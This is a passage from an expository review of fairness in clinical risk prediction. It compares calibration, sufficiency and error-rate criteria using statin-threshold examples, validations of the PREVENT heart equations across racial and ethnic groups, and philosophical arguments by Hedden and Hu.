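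Foryciarz and colleagues use the term "implied threshold" for a group's real risk at the cut-off. For a cut-off t and group a, it is P(Y = 1 | R = t, A = a), the height of the group's calibration curve at t. They subtract it from t to get the threshold calibration error, which here is 0, +2.5 and −2.5 percentage points. Sufficiency at a score of 7.5% means that every group has the same implied threshold. Calibration by group also requires this threshold to equal the one the guideline committee chose.

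The study of cardiovascular mortality cites an analysis of three big cohorts in which the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150%. If that error applied evenly at every level of risk, a predicted risk at the 7.5% cut-off corresponded to an actual risk of 3.0% to 4.3%. In the first external validation, in 2014, predictions were accurate below 7.5% but too high above it, where the guidelines would put people on statins.

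*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* compared the equations with a model fitted to the veterans' own records, using five-year rather than ten-year risk. The equations overestimated risk for both Black and white men and women. They put 18.6% of white men and 13.6% of Black men above a five-year risk threshold of 3.75% when the local model put them below it. They also put 3.9% of white women and 5.2% of Black women in a higher risk category than the local model did. These shares depend on how many people in each group were near a threshold as well as on the size of the error, so they do not show how far sufficiency failed.

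### Recalibration and equalised odds compared

Foryciarz and colleagues tested two repairs on data from 25,619 people in six American cohort studies. They trained a new model on 80% of the participants, with race and sex among its inputs, and kept 10% for recalibration and 10% for testing. One repair recalibrated this model separately for Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. The other retrained it with a penalty for differences between these groups in false positive or false negative rates at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds. They also tested the original equations and a published revision of them.

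The table converts their threshold errors into implied thresholds. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the error across the four groups, in percentage points.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Spread | Real risk at a score of 20% | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Pooled Cohort Equations | 7.5% | 1.8 | – | 5.3 |
| New model, no adjustment | 6.3% | 0.4 | 19.4% | 1.6 |
| New model, recalibrated by group | 7.6% | under 0.4 | 20.0% | 3.8 |
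| New model, trained for equalised odds | 4.2% | 1.1 | 43.6% | 3.9 |

The revised equations were exactly calibrated at 7.5% for the population as a whole, and their overall calibration error was smaller than the new model's. But their calibration at that cut-off varied more between the four groups, which only a check of each group at the cut-off could show.

Recalibration by group corrected calibration at the 7.5% cut-off but made false negative rates differ more between groups, raising their standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. At the 20% cut-off, it made calibration worse for some groups. The implied threshold for Black men rose from 16.7% to 27.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 40%. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect that the recalibration sample was too small, with 2,562 people, few of them at high risk.

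Training for equalised odds reduced the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points, and the C statistic hardly changed (0.822, compared with 0.827). But it moved the scores closer to the average. A doctor who followed the guidelines with this model would start statins at a real risk of about 4%, and a score of 20% would correspond to a real risk of about 44%. A patient with a real risk of 30% would score below 20% and might miss the high-intensity treatment that the guidelines suggest. Foryciarz and colleagues concluded that comparing error rates can mislead when guidelines fix the treatment threshold.

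### Accurate scores and unequal error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even when every score is right. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, each patient's score equals their real risk, and everyone who scores 7.5% or above gets a statin.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Patients with a 5% risk | 200 | 300 |
| Patients with a 10% risk | 300 | 150 |
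| Patients with a 20% risk | 300 | 50 |
| Expected events without treatment | 104 | 50 |
| Events among those selected for a statin | 90 of 600 (15.0%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |
| Events among those not selected | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 25 of 800 (3.1%) |
| False positive rate | 510 of 896 (57%) | 175 of 950 (18%) |
| False negative rate | 14 of 104 (13%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

All the differences come from how many patients each group has at each level of risk. A larger share of group 1 is above the cut-off, which raises its false positive rate and lowers its false negative rate. A larger share of its selected patients have a 20% risk, which raises the event rate among those selected. The incompatibility theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues show that these differences cannot all be removed while the groups' event rates differ.

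### Net benefit

To judge whether group 2's 50% false negative rate is a fault, one has to weigh missed events against unnecessary treatment. Net benefit does this with the treatment threshold t:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) follows from what a threshold means. Someone who is undecided about treating a patient with risk t judges that a probability t of helping balances a probability 1 − t of treating needlessly. The harm of one needless treatment is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of one useful treatment. At a threshold of 7.5%, the weight is 0.081, so one useful treatment makes up for about 12 needless ones.

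In group 1, net benefit is 0.090 − 0.510 × 0.081, or about 0.049, which is equivalent to finding 49 future cases per 1,000 patients with no needless treatment. In group 2, it is 0.011, or 11 per 1,000. Giving everyone a statin would yield a net benefit of 31 per 1,000 in group 1 and −27 per 1,000 in group 2, where the needless treatments would outweigh the useful ones.

Treating one patient with risk r adds (r − t)/(1 − t) to the total, which is positive only if r is above t. The number of other high-risk people in the patient's group makes no difference. As Pfohl and colleagues argue, a score calibrated in every group should therefore have the same cut-off in each, provided the benefits and harms of treatment at a given risk are also the same.

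Moving one group's cut-off to bring the error rates closer together lowers that group's net benefit without helping the other group. If group 2's cut-off fell to 5%, its false positive rate would rise to 48% and its false negative rate would fall to 20%, much closer to group 1's. But its net benefit would drop from 10.8 to 2.7 per 1,000, because 300 people with a 5% risk would get a drug that is not worth taking at that risk. If group 1's cut-off rose to 20% instead, its error rates would be 27% and 42%, closer to group 2's, but its net benefit would drop from 48.6 to 40.5 per 1,000.

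### Fairness penalties on real patients

Pfohl and colleagues (2020) examined such trade-offs across many clinical models. They used records from 198,644 patients in Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million in an insurance claims database and 26,170 in intensive care. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each combination, they retrained the model with increasingly strong penalties for violating independence, separation or equality of opportunity.

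Without a penalty for unequal error rates, the models were usually well calibrated in every group, although they ranked patients by risk much more accurately in some groups than in others. For readmission at Stanford, the C statistic was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.77 for Hispanic patients. Adding a penalty almost always made predictions worse for all groups, which is why the groups became more alike, and it generally worsened calibration within groups too. In the Stanford readmission models, the strongest penalty for violating equality of opportunity by sex even left a larger violation than no penalty did.

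Penalties for violating independence had more varied effects. One raised the C statistic for predicting readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but the test set contained only about 45 readmitted Black patients, so chance could easily account for the gain. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs, which might be smaller if fairness were imposed as a strict constraint.

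Their 2022 study returned to statins, using insurance claims for adults aged 40 to 75. It measured net benefit as events prevented minus a fixed harm for each person treated. The researchers compared ordinary training on everyone's data with alternatives such as a separate model for each group, penalties for unequal accuracy, and methods that concentrate on the group with the worst predictions. No alternative consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training. Where one did, the advantage came from better calibration at the threshold. Once the researchers moved each model's cut-off to the score at which the real risk was 7.5% or 20%, none of the alternatives beat ordinary training for any group.

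The researchers then trained models with a penalty for unequal error rates. Without the penalty, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with how common heart attacks and strokes were in each group. A light penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk somewhat. A heavy penalty pulled predictions towards the average and lowered net benefit in every group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration, not from poorer ranking, so moving the cut-offs recovered most of it. But moving them also made the error rates at least as unequal as they had been under ordinary training.

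These results follow partly from using net benefit as the measure. Net benefit gives no weight to equality between groups, and when a score is calibrated, no rule based on it has a higher net benefit than treating everyone above the threshold. The experiments, however, show that fairness penalties did not help the models learn more about poorly served groups, which could not have been deduced from the arithmetic alone. The three studies are also not fully independent, since Pfohl, Foryciarz and their colleague Nigam Shah worked on all of them.

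### Making the decision itself satisfy sufficiency

Using a cut-off to turn a score into a decision preserves independence and separation but generally not sufficiency, as the unequal predictive values in the example show. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show how to restore sufficiency with the least loss of accuracy. For each group, they find every pair of event rates (one among selected patients and one among the rest) that a decision rule could produce from the calibrated scores. They keep the pairs that are achievable in every group and search the boundary of that set for the best one.

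Rules that give both groups the same event rates among selected patients and among the others usually differ between groups and leave some decisions to chance. In the example, one solution selects everyone with a 20% risk, plus a random 272 of the 300 group 1 patients at 10% and a random 45 of the 150 group 2 patients at 10%. In both groups, about 15.2% of selected patients and 3.9% of the others then have events. But a patient with a 10% risk has a 91% chance of getting a statin in group 1 and a 30% chance in group 2.

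On the COMPAS data, the method was only slightly less accurate than the best unconstrained rule (0.677 compared with 0.681). It flagged white defendants at scores of 7 or higher and everyone else at scores of 6 or higher. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, whereas the statin threshold weights a missed event about 12 times as heavily as a needless prescription. Equal predictive values are most useful to people who see only the decision, such as a clinic that receives referrals without the scores. A doctor who can see that a patient's risk is 10% gains nothing from the method, and would find it hard to explain to the patient why race and a random draw had decided the prescription.

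### When error rates matter

Error rates describe what happens to the people who fall ill. In the example, half of the people in group 2 who are heading for a heart attack or stroke get no statin, compared with 13% in group 1. Nancy Cole made the same complaint about college admissions, and calibrating the score does not resolve it. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of metric a policy choice, because the consequences of each kind of error differ between settings such as critical-care triage and screening.

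A high false negative rate can also be a sign that a score is inaccurate. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* reports that, in a study of 109,490 patients, heart-risk models had lower true positive rates for women and tended to underestimate their risk. The lower rates alone could be due to fewer women having events, but the underestimation is an error on any view of fairness, and correcting it would also catch more of the women who go on to have events.

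As the redlining example showed, calibration cannot reveal every such problem. Suppose the 300 people in group 2 with a score of 5% are 100 people with a 13% risk and 200 with a 1% risk, and that a further test could tell them apart. Treating the 100 at higher risk would raise group 2's net benefit from 10.8 to 16.8 per 1,000 and cut its false negative rate from 50% to 24%. Pfohl and colleagues accept that a calibrated model can mislead in this way when it predicts poorly for one group. The remedy is the extra test, because lowering the cut-off to 5% would treat not only the same 100 people but also 200 who have almost nothing to gain.

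Calibration is also less useful for setting a treatment threshold when people at the same risk benefit differently from treatment. In the 2022 study's model, a statin prevents 27.5% of events, so a break-even risk of 7.5% implies a harm equivalent to 0.275 × 0.075, or about 0.021 events per person treated. If statins prevented only 20% of events in some group but did the same harm, the break-even risk there would be 0.021/0.20, or about 10%. A perfectly calibrated score with a 7.5% cut-off would then overtreat that group. Foryciarz and colleagues warn that the guideline thresholds often ignore social conditions that affect how well treatment works. Equalising error rates would not correct the cut-off either, because those rates depend on how risk is distributed in a group and not on how well the drug works.

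Scarcity also weakens the argument for a fixed threshold. When there are too few places for everyone above the threshold, as when intensive care is rationed, groups can lose different amounts of benefit even if sufficiency holds.

### What clinical fairness studies measure

Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires researchers to report on fairness when they publish a clinical prediction model. It gives little guidance on which fairness measure to use. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, researchers most often choose equal sensitivity, or equal sensitivity and specificity. These are the error-rate criteria that fit worst with fixed treatment thresholds.

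The 2025 version of the review by Matos and colleagues counts 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies and shows how little of this work concerns treatment decisions. Only 18 of the metrics were designed for healthcare. More than half depend on a cut-off, which researchers may have chosen without a clinical reason. Only five compare calibration, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness.

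Matos and colleagues rate equalised odds "inadvisable" as a single metric because it merges two kinds of error and is hard to interpret. They do see some value in reporting true and false positive rates side by side. They consider equal calibration desirable in principle, but want a calibration plot for each group because single-number summaries can mislead. They also suggest asking whether a model performs acceptably for every group, instead of requiring identical performance.

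Net benefit needs the same care when compared between groups, because it tends to be lower where the outcome is rarer. In the example above, it is 49 per 1,000 in group 1 and 11 per 1,000 in group 2, although no other cut-off would serve either group better. Comparing two scores or two treatment rules within the same group is more informative, because the number of people who will have the event is the same for both.

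## The PREVENT heart equations, which dropped race

The Pooled Cohort Equations had one version for Black patients and another for everyone else, so two people who differed only in race could get different scores. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement that does not use race. PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events) estimates the chance that an adult aged 30 to 79 will develop cardiovascular disease within 10 or 30 years. It gives one figure for heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths, another for heart failure, and a third for all of these together. US guidelines on statins adopted it in March 2026, and *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* discusses it as part of the 2025 guideline on high blood pressure.

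Critics of the older equations objected that race is a social category that tracks biology poorly, and that using it could lead doctors to treat similar patients differently. Others thought race stood in for social conditions, including racism, that do affect risk. Gauen, Petito and colleagues, in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, describe PREVENT's approach as fairness through unawareness, with an optional measure of social conditions.

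The base equation uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and medication, much as before, and adds an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. The full equation can also use blood sugar (HbA1c), protein in the urine, and the Social Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by disadvantage. No single input replaced race. The developers used records of 3.2 million adults from 1992 to 2022, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

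As the first section explained, a score that omits race can still fail sufficiency for race. Only follow-up data can show whether PREVENT does.

### Seven validations

Three of the main studies come from Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which insures and treats its members. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied middle-aged and older adults (*Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*), and Gauen and colleagues studied people in their thirties. Au, Zhang and colleagues separated Asian adults by ethnicity (*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, 2026). Yan, Bacong and colleagues also separated Asian adults by ethnicity, using primary care patients of Sutter Health in northern California (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2025).

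*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested the equations on US veterans. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used records from Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* summarises a study of four academic health systems.

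| Study | Patients | Follow-up | C statistic | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (Sutter) | 361,778 | Mean 8.1 years | Black 0.77, White 0.79, Hispanic 0.80, Asian 0.83 | Slope: Asian 0.84, Hispanic 1.02, Black 1.16, White 1.18 |
| Zhou and colleagues (Kaiser)* | 559,241 aged 40–75, without diabetes or statins | Median 10 years | 0.74 overall | Predicted/observed: 0.85 to 1.36 across groups |
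| Au and colleagues (Kaiser) | 542,848 | Median 10 years | White 0.76, Pacific Islander 0.76, Asian 0.77 | Predicted/observed: White 0.84, Pacific Islander 0.86, Asian 1.18 |
| Gauen and colleagues (Kaiser) | 161,202 aged 30–39 | Means of 6.8 to 7.5 years | White 0.68, Hispanic 0.70, Black 0.72, Asian/Pacific Islander 0.72 | Predicted/observed: Black 0.54, White 0.96, Asian/Pacific Islander 0.96, Hispanic 1.07 |
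| Mathew and colleagues (veterans) | 2,500,291, 94% men | Median 5.8 years | White 0.65, Black 0.68, Hispanic 0.70, Asian/Pacific Islander 0.70 | Slope: 1.09 overall, "similar" across groups |
| American College of Cardiology (four systems)* | 270,320 | 10 years | "Moderate" in all four | Risk underestimated in three systems; results by race varied |
| Hong and colleagues (Duke) | 127,151 with complete records; 406,230 with gaps filled in | Up to 8 years; tested 5-year risk | 0.75 to 0.77 by sex | More underestimation when gaps were filled in |

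*These rows cover heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths. The others include heart failure.

PREVENT is better calibrated than its predecessor, the Pooled Cohort Equations, in most of these populations. At Kaiser, the older equations predicted 1.80 to 2.18 times as many events as occurred. But both scores ranked patients equally well, each with a C statistic of 0.741.

That comparison also affects what counts as good calibration. Zhou and colleagues call PREVENT "well calibrated" with ratios of predicted to observed risk from 0.85 to 1.36, which is reasonable compared with a ratio of 2. But if those errors applied evenly at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an observed risk of 11.8% at the low end of that range and 7.4% at the high end.

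### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the disagreement is in the wording. Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT "accurately predicted" events across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations, whereas Au and colleagues call for models tailored to different groups. Their results for the broad groups are nearly the same. For Asian patients, the slope of 0.84 at Sutter implies that observed risk was about 0.84 times predicted risk, and the corresponding figure at Kaiser is 0.85 (1/1.18). For White patients, the figures are 1.18 at Sutter and 1.19 at Kaiser.

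The slope is interpreted differently here than in the first section, where a slope below 1 meant that predictions were too extreme. Yan and colleagues sort patients into tenths by predicted risk, fit a straight line to the observed rates, and interpret a slope below 1 as overprediction. This works only if the line passes close to the origin. Suppose three equal groups have predicted risks of 1%, 3% and 5% and observed risks of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.5%. The slope is exactly 1, but the score predicts 20% too many events. Something like this seems to have happened with Sutter's Asian Indian patients. Their slope of 0.99 was the best of any Asian subgroup, but the ratio of predicted to observed events was at least 1.23 in all of those subgroups.

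Sutter's ratios have a different problem, because they compare a ten-year prediction with events from a shorter follow-up. For Hispanic patients, the predicted risk was 5.8% and the observed risk was 5.5%, which is the 2,249 patients who had an event divided by all 40,897. Their follow-up averaged 7.7 years. If events had continued at the same rate, the ten-year risk would have been about 6.9%, and PREVENT would have underestimated it by about 16%. The same rough adjustment lowers the ratio for Chinese patients from 1.54 to about 1.3, close to the 1.29 at Kaiser. The Kaiser studies used the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts people only for as long as the researchers could observe them.

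Health systems also record different events. Kaiser's researchers counted heart failure only if it appeared in a hospital discharge diagnosis, while Sutter's also accepted diagnoses from outpatient visits. Kaiser has insurance claims for treatment elsewhere in the United States but no record of unreported treatment abroad. If members of some groups more often went abroad for care, their observed risk would be too low and PREVENT would appear to overestimate their risk. Treatment also matters, and *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) notes that PREVENT's development did not fully account for statin use during follow-up.

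Missing data can change both the predictions and who is in the study. Sutter's researchers excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients who were missing at least one input. At Kaiser, about 30% of adults in the 2026 study had no smoking status on record, and Au and colleagues treated them as non-smokers, which lowers the predictions for any who did smoke. At Duke, only 31% of the larger cohort had complete records. When the researchers filled the gaps with the median value for the patient's race and sex, PREVENT underestimated risk more. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* describes an academic health system where 31% of patients had complete data and calibration was worst for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and for those in the most deprived areas.

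Some of the differences between places are probably real. PREVENT predicted an average risk of 5% or 6% at each of the four academic systems, but this was close to the observed rate only at Penn Medicine. It underestimated risk more for women at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, and more for men at Mount Sinai, so no national correction by sex could fix all three. The Duke researchers found that adapting the equations to local data improved calibration only modestly. In comments quoted by AJMC (2026), they still advise health systems to check calibration in each subgroup before using the equations, especially where a fixed risk threshold guides treatment.

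### What a predicted 10% meant at Kaiser

Au and colleagues divide predicted risk by observed risk, so a ratio above 1 means overestimation. If the ratio is the same at every level of risk, dividing 10% by it gives the average observed risk among people whose predicted risk is 10%.

| Group | Adults | C statistic, base | Predicted/observed, base | Risk behind a predicted 10%, base | Predicted/observed, full | Risk behind a predicted 10%, full |
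|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.764 | 0.84 | 11.9% | 0.63 | 15.9% |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.757 | 0.86 | 11.6% | 0.74 | 13.5% |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 0.773 | 1.18 | 8.5% | 0.96 | 10.4% |
| Southeast Asian† | 5,197 | 0.755 | 1.04 | 9.6% | 0.83 | 12.0% |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 0.760 | 1.06 | 9.4% | 0.91 | 11.0% |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 0.761 | 1.08 | 9.3% | 0.84 | 11.9% |
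| Japanese | 5,226 | 0.757 | 1.23 | 8.1% | 0.98 | 10.2% |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 0.738 | 1.23 | 8.1% | 0.97 | 10.3% |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 0.806 | 1.29 | 7.8% | 0.99 | 10.1% |
| Korean | 5,843 | 0.748 | 1.39 | 7.2% | 1.07 | 9.3% |

†Other than Vietnamese.

With the base equation, White adults with a predicted risk of 10% were on average about 1.4 times as likely to have an event as Asian adults with the same prediction, and about 1.65 times as likely as Korean adults. The confidence intervals for the smaller groups are wide, but those for Korean adults (1.24 to 1.56) and Southeast Asian adults (0.91 to 1.19) do not overlap. For heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths alone, the ratios were higher, at 1.49 for Chinese adults and 1.50 for Korean adults.

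This barely shows in the C statistics, which are 0.764 for White adults and 0.773 for Asian adults. PREVENT ranked Chinese adults by risk more accurately than it ranked any other group, but it overestimated their risk by 29%.

Broad categories also hide errors. Many datasets group Pacific Islanders with Asians, but here the equations overestimated risk for Asians and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders. Because there were more than 14 Asian adults for every Pacific Islander, a combined figure would have shown only overestimation. A single study cannot settle how finely to divide a population.

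Sutter's Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, weight, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function and rates of diabetes. Yet all three PREVENT equations overestimated risk for the Filipino patients and were about right for the Mexican patients. This suggests that the gaps come at least partly from some difference between the groups that the equations' inputs don't capture.

Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities* says PREVENT has "strong overall ability to predict" risk but overestimates or underestimates it for some groups. "Strong" describes how well PREVENT ranks people by risk better than it describes its calibration, because the base equation's average predictions were off by about 15% or more for White, Pacific Islander, Japanese, Vietnamese, Chinese and Korean adults.

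Compared with the base equation, the full equation brought the average prediction for Asian adults almost exactly into line with their outcomes. But it made the underestimation for White adults much worse, so the gap between the groups grew from a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The full equation was therefore more accurate on average for Asian adults, while the base equation came closer to sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. Missing data weaken this comparison, since about three quarters of White adults and 70% of Asian adults had no HbA1c result, and even more had no urine test.

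### "Fair calibration" in young adults

Medical researchers have begun to report fairness measures from machine learning by name. Gauen and colleagues take two of theirs from *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship* (2022). One is concordance imparity, the gap between the highest and lowest C statistic of any group. The other is "fair calibration", which they assess in three steps:

1. For each group, they run the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a χ² test across tenths of predicted risk like the one in the Framingham study. If every group has a p-value above 0.05, the score passes.
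2. If any group fails, they compare prediction errors between each pair of groups. If none of these tests finds a significant difference, the score still passes.
3. If it fails both checks, they classify its calibration as biased.

The first check tests calibration by group. The second is closer to sufficiency because it allows errors that are similar in every group. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Weiss, 2023) defines fair calibration by the first check alone. In both versions, a non-significant result counts as a pass, so small groups pass more easily.

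Suppose a score predicts 2% for everyone in a group and 3% have the event in each tenth. With 10,000 people, the test statistic is

10 × (30 − 20)² / (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 51,

far above the limit of about 17. With 1,000 people it is 5.1, and the score passes although its error is just as large. In the Kaiser study, the only group to pass the first check was Asian and Pacific Islander adults, who had the fewest events (143). Hispanic adults had 512 events and failed, even though predictions for them were only 7% too high on average.

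PREVENT also failed the second check. Its errors for Black adults differed significantly from those for every other group, so sample size does not explain the failure. The ratio of 0.54 means that a Black adult in their thirties with a predicted risk of 1% had a real risk of about 1.9%. Discrimination counted as fair, with a concordance imparity of 0.04, but the confidence interval runs up to 0.22, so the evidence that PREVENT ranks risk equally well across groups is weaker than the label suggests.

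Error rates would also have failed to show that PREVENT was underestimating Black adults' risk by almost half. At a cut-off of 3.5%, it flagged between 14% and 25% of the people who went on to have an event, depending on the group, and the share was highest among Black adults. An auditor who compared only this share, the sensitivity, might have concluded that PREVENT worked best for them.

Adding the Social Deprivation Index raised the ratio for Black adults only from 0.54 to 0.55. About 38% of both Black and Hispanic adults lived in the three most deprived tenths of neighbourhoods, yet 1.4% of the Black adults had an event, compared with 0.6% of the Hispanic adults. The index had nearly the same distribution in both groups, so adding it could hardly account for that difference. Gauen and colleagues suggest adding individual measures such as income, education and access to care, which modestly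 improved calibration in an earlier study.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond this population. The researchers started with roughly 1.07 million Kaiser members in their twenties and thirties without known disease, and excluded three quarters of them because an input was missing or out of range. Young adults who have had their cholesterol and kidneys tested may be less healthy than those who have not. Other evaluations, covering adults up to 79, found smaller differences by race.

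### Ranking patients from different groups

A C statistic for each group compares patients only with others in the same group. Doubling every score in one group would therefore leave the C statistics unchanged but move that group's members ahead of equally sick people in others. Two proposals from 2026 try to capture this. *Towards Fair Predictions* defines a cross-group version,

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, Aᵢ = a, Aⱼ = b),

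where T is the time until the event. It is the chance that a person from group a who has the event first also has the higher score, when compared with a person from group b.

The paper applied this to PREVENT in about 20,000 patients. PREVENT ranked pairs correctly 81.5% of the time when a man had the event before a woman, and 75.5% when the woman had it first. But within each sex, it ranked pairs correctly more often for women (82.5%) than for men (74.5%), so comparing ordinary C statistics would have suggested that PREVENT favoured women. A stroke model in the same paper had a much wider gap, ranking 83% of pairs correctly when the Black patient had the stroke first and 62% when the White patient did.

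Such gaps can appear even when a score is correct. In the previous section's invented statin example, every patient's score equalled their real risk, and the C statistics within the two groups are 0.70 and 0.71. When a patient from the higher-risk group who has an event is compared with an event-free patient from the lower-risk group, the patient who has the event has the higher score 89% of the time, counting ties as half. When the patient who has the event is from the lower-risk group and the event-free patient is from the higher-risk group, the figure is 47%, which is worse than chance. Like the unequal error rates in that example, this asymmetry comes entirely from the groups' different distributions of risk. *Towards Fair Predictions* therefore places its measure under separation, not sufficiency.

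The comparisons become unwieldy with many groups, since four groups already give 16 values. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single figure for each group, based on every pair that includes at least one of its members. They tested PREVENT on 166,088 patients, using heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths as the outcome.

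| Measure | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| C statistic within the group, time until event | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Group-level figure, time until event | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| C statistic within the group, event yes or no | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| Group-level figure, event yes or no | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |

The new figures reveal differences that the within-group ones miss, but they contradict each other. With the same scores and patients, PREVENT ranks Asian patients best if the analyst uses the time until the event and worst if the analyst records only whether it happened. This makes it hard to say whether Asian patients gain or lose. Wang and colleagues caution that their measures do not capture calibration and should not be used alone to test fairness.

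Cross-group ranking matters most when patients compete for something scarce, such as a place on a waiting list. *Towards Fair Predictions* acknowledges that ranking may matter less than calibration when a cheap preventive treatment is available to everyone who qualifies. Statins are that kind of treatment, so the bigger practical problem for a Korean adult at Kaiser is that a predicted risk of 10% may really be closer to 7%.

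## Calibration in many overlapping groups

At Kaiser, a PREVENT score of 10% went with an average risk of about 12% among White adults and 7% among Korean adults. But a Korean adult is also a man or a woman, rich or poor, born locally or abroad, and a score can be right on average for one of these groups and wrong for another. A doctor therefore may not be able to take a score at face value even if it is calibrated by group, though writers on fairness often say such a score "means the same thing" whoever receives it.

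### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration. He lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, describes a way of predicting that seems plainly fair, and shows that it can violate ten of them at once, all but calibration.

In his example, each person is randomly given a coin and assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses this chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would be expected to do as well. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

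| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Heads, among those predicted tails | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
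| Average score of people with heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people with tails | 31% | 48% |

Both rooms have the same base rate, so the difference in error rates cannot come from unequal base rates, the usual explanation. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of landing heads closer to 50%. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The example does not rule out calibration by group, since a coin labelled 75% has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room.

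The example satisfies calibration, but that does not show that fairness requires it, so Hedden argues for this separately. If a score were miscalibrated by group, the same number would be evidence of different risks in different groups, which "seems to amount to treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership". He adds in a footnote that fairness may require only sufficiency, in which case whether the score is also the correct probability would be a matter of accuracy. He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, because an algorithm's internal workings may matter too.

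In a variation, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores depend on the room. If fairness required both calibration and ignoring group membership, no score could be fair. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership. The developers of PREVENT followed it when they left out race.

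*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises one reply, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that the rooms are unlike race, which has a history of oppression and affects people's lives, but he answers that a single fair case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. That answer supports his argument against the ten criteria better than his argument for calibration. Unlike any score a doctor has, his labels give each coin's true chance, so they are calibrated in any group that someone could name before the toss.

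### One patient in many groups

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration by race, or by any other chosen grouping, does not determine what one person's score means. In her example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The table gives the share who have the outcome, and each combination of race, age and sex contains the same number of people.

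| | Male | Female | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone with a score of 8 | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three. Knowing her job or her blood pressure might change the estimate again. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates do not show which class to use for a particular person.

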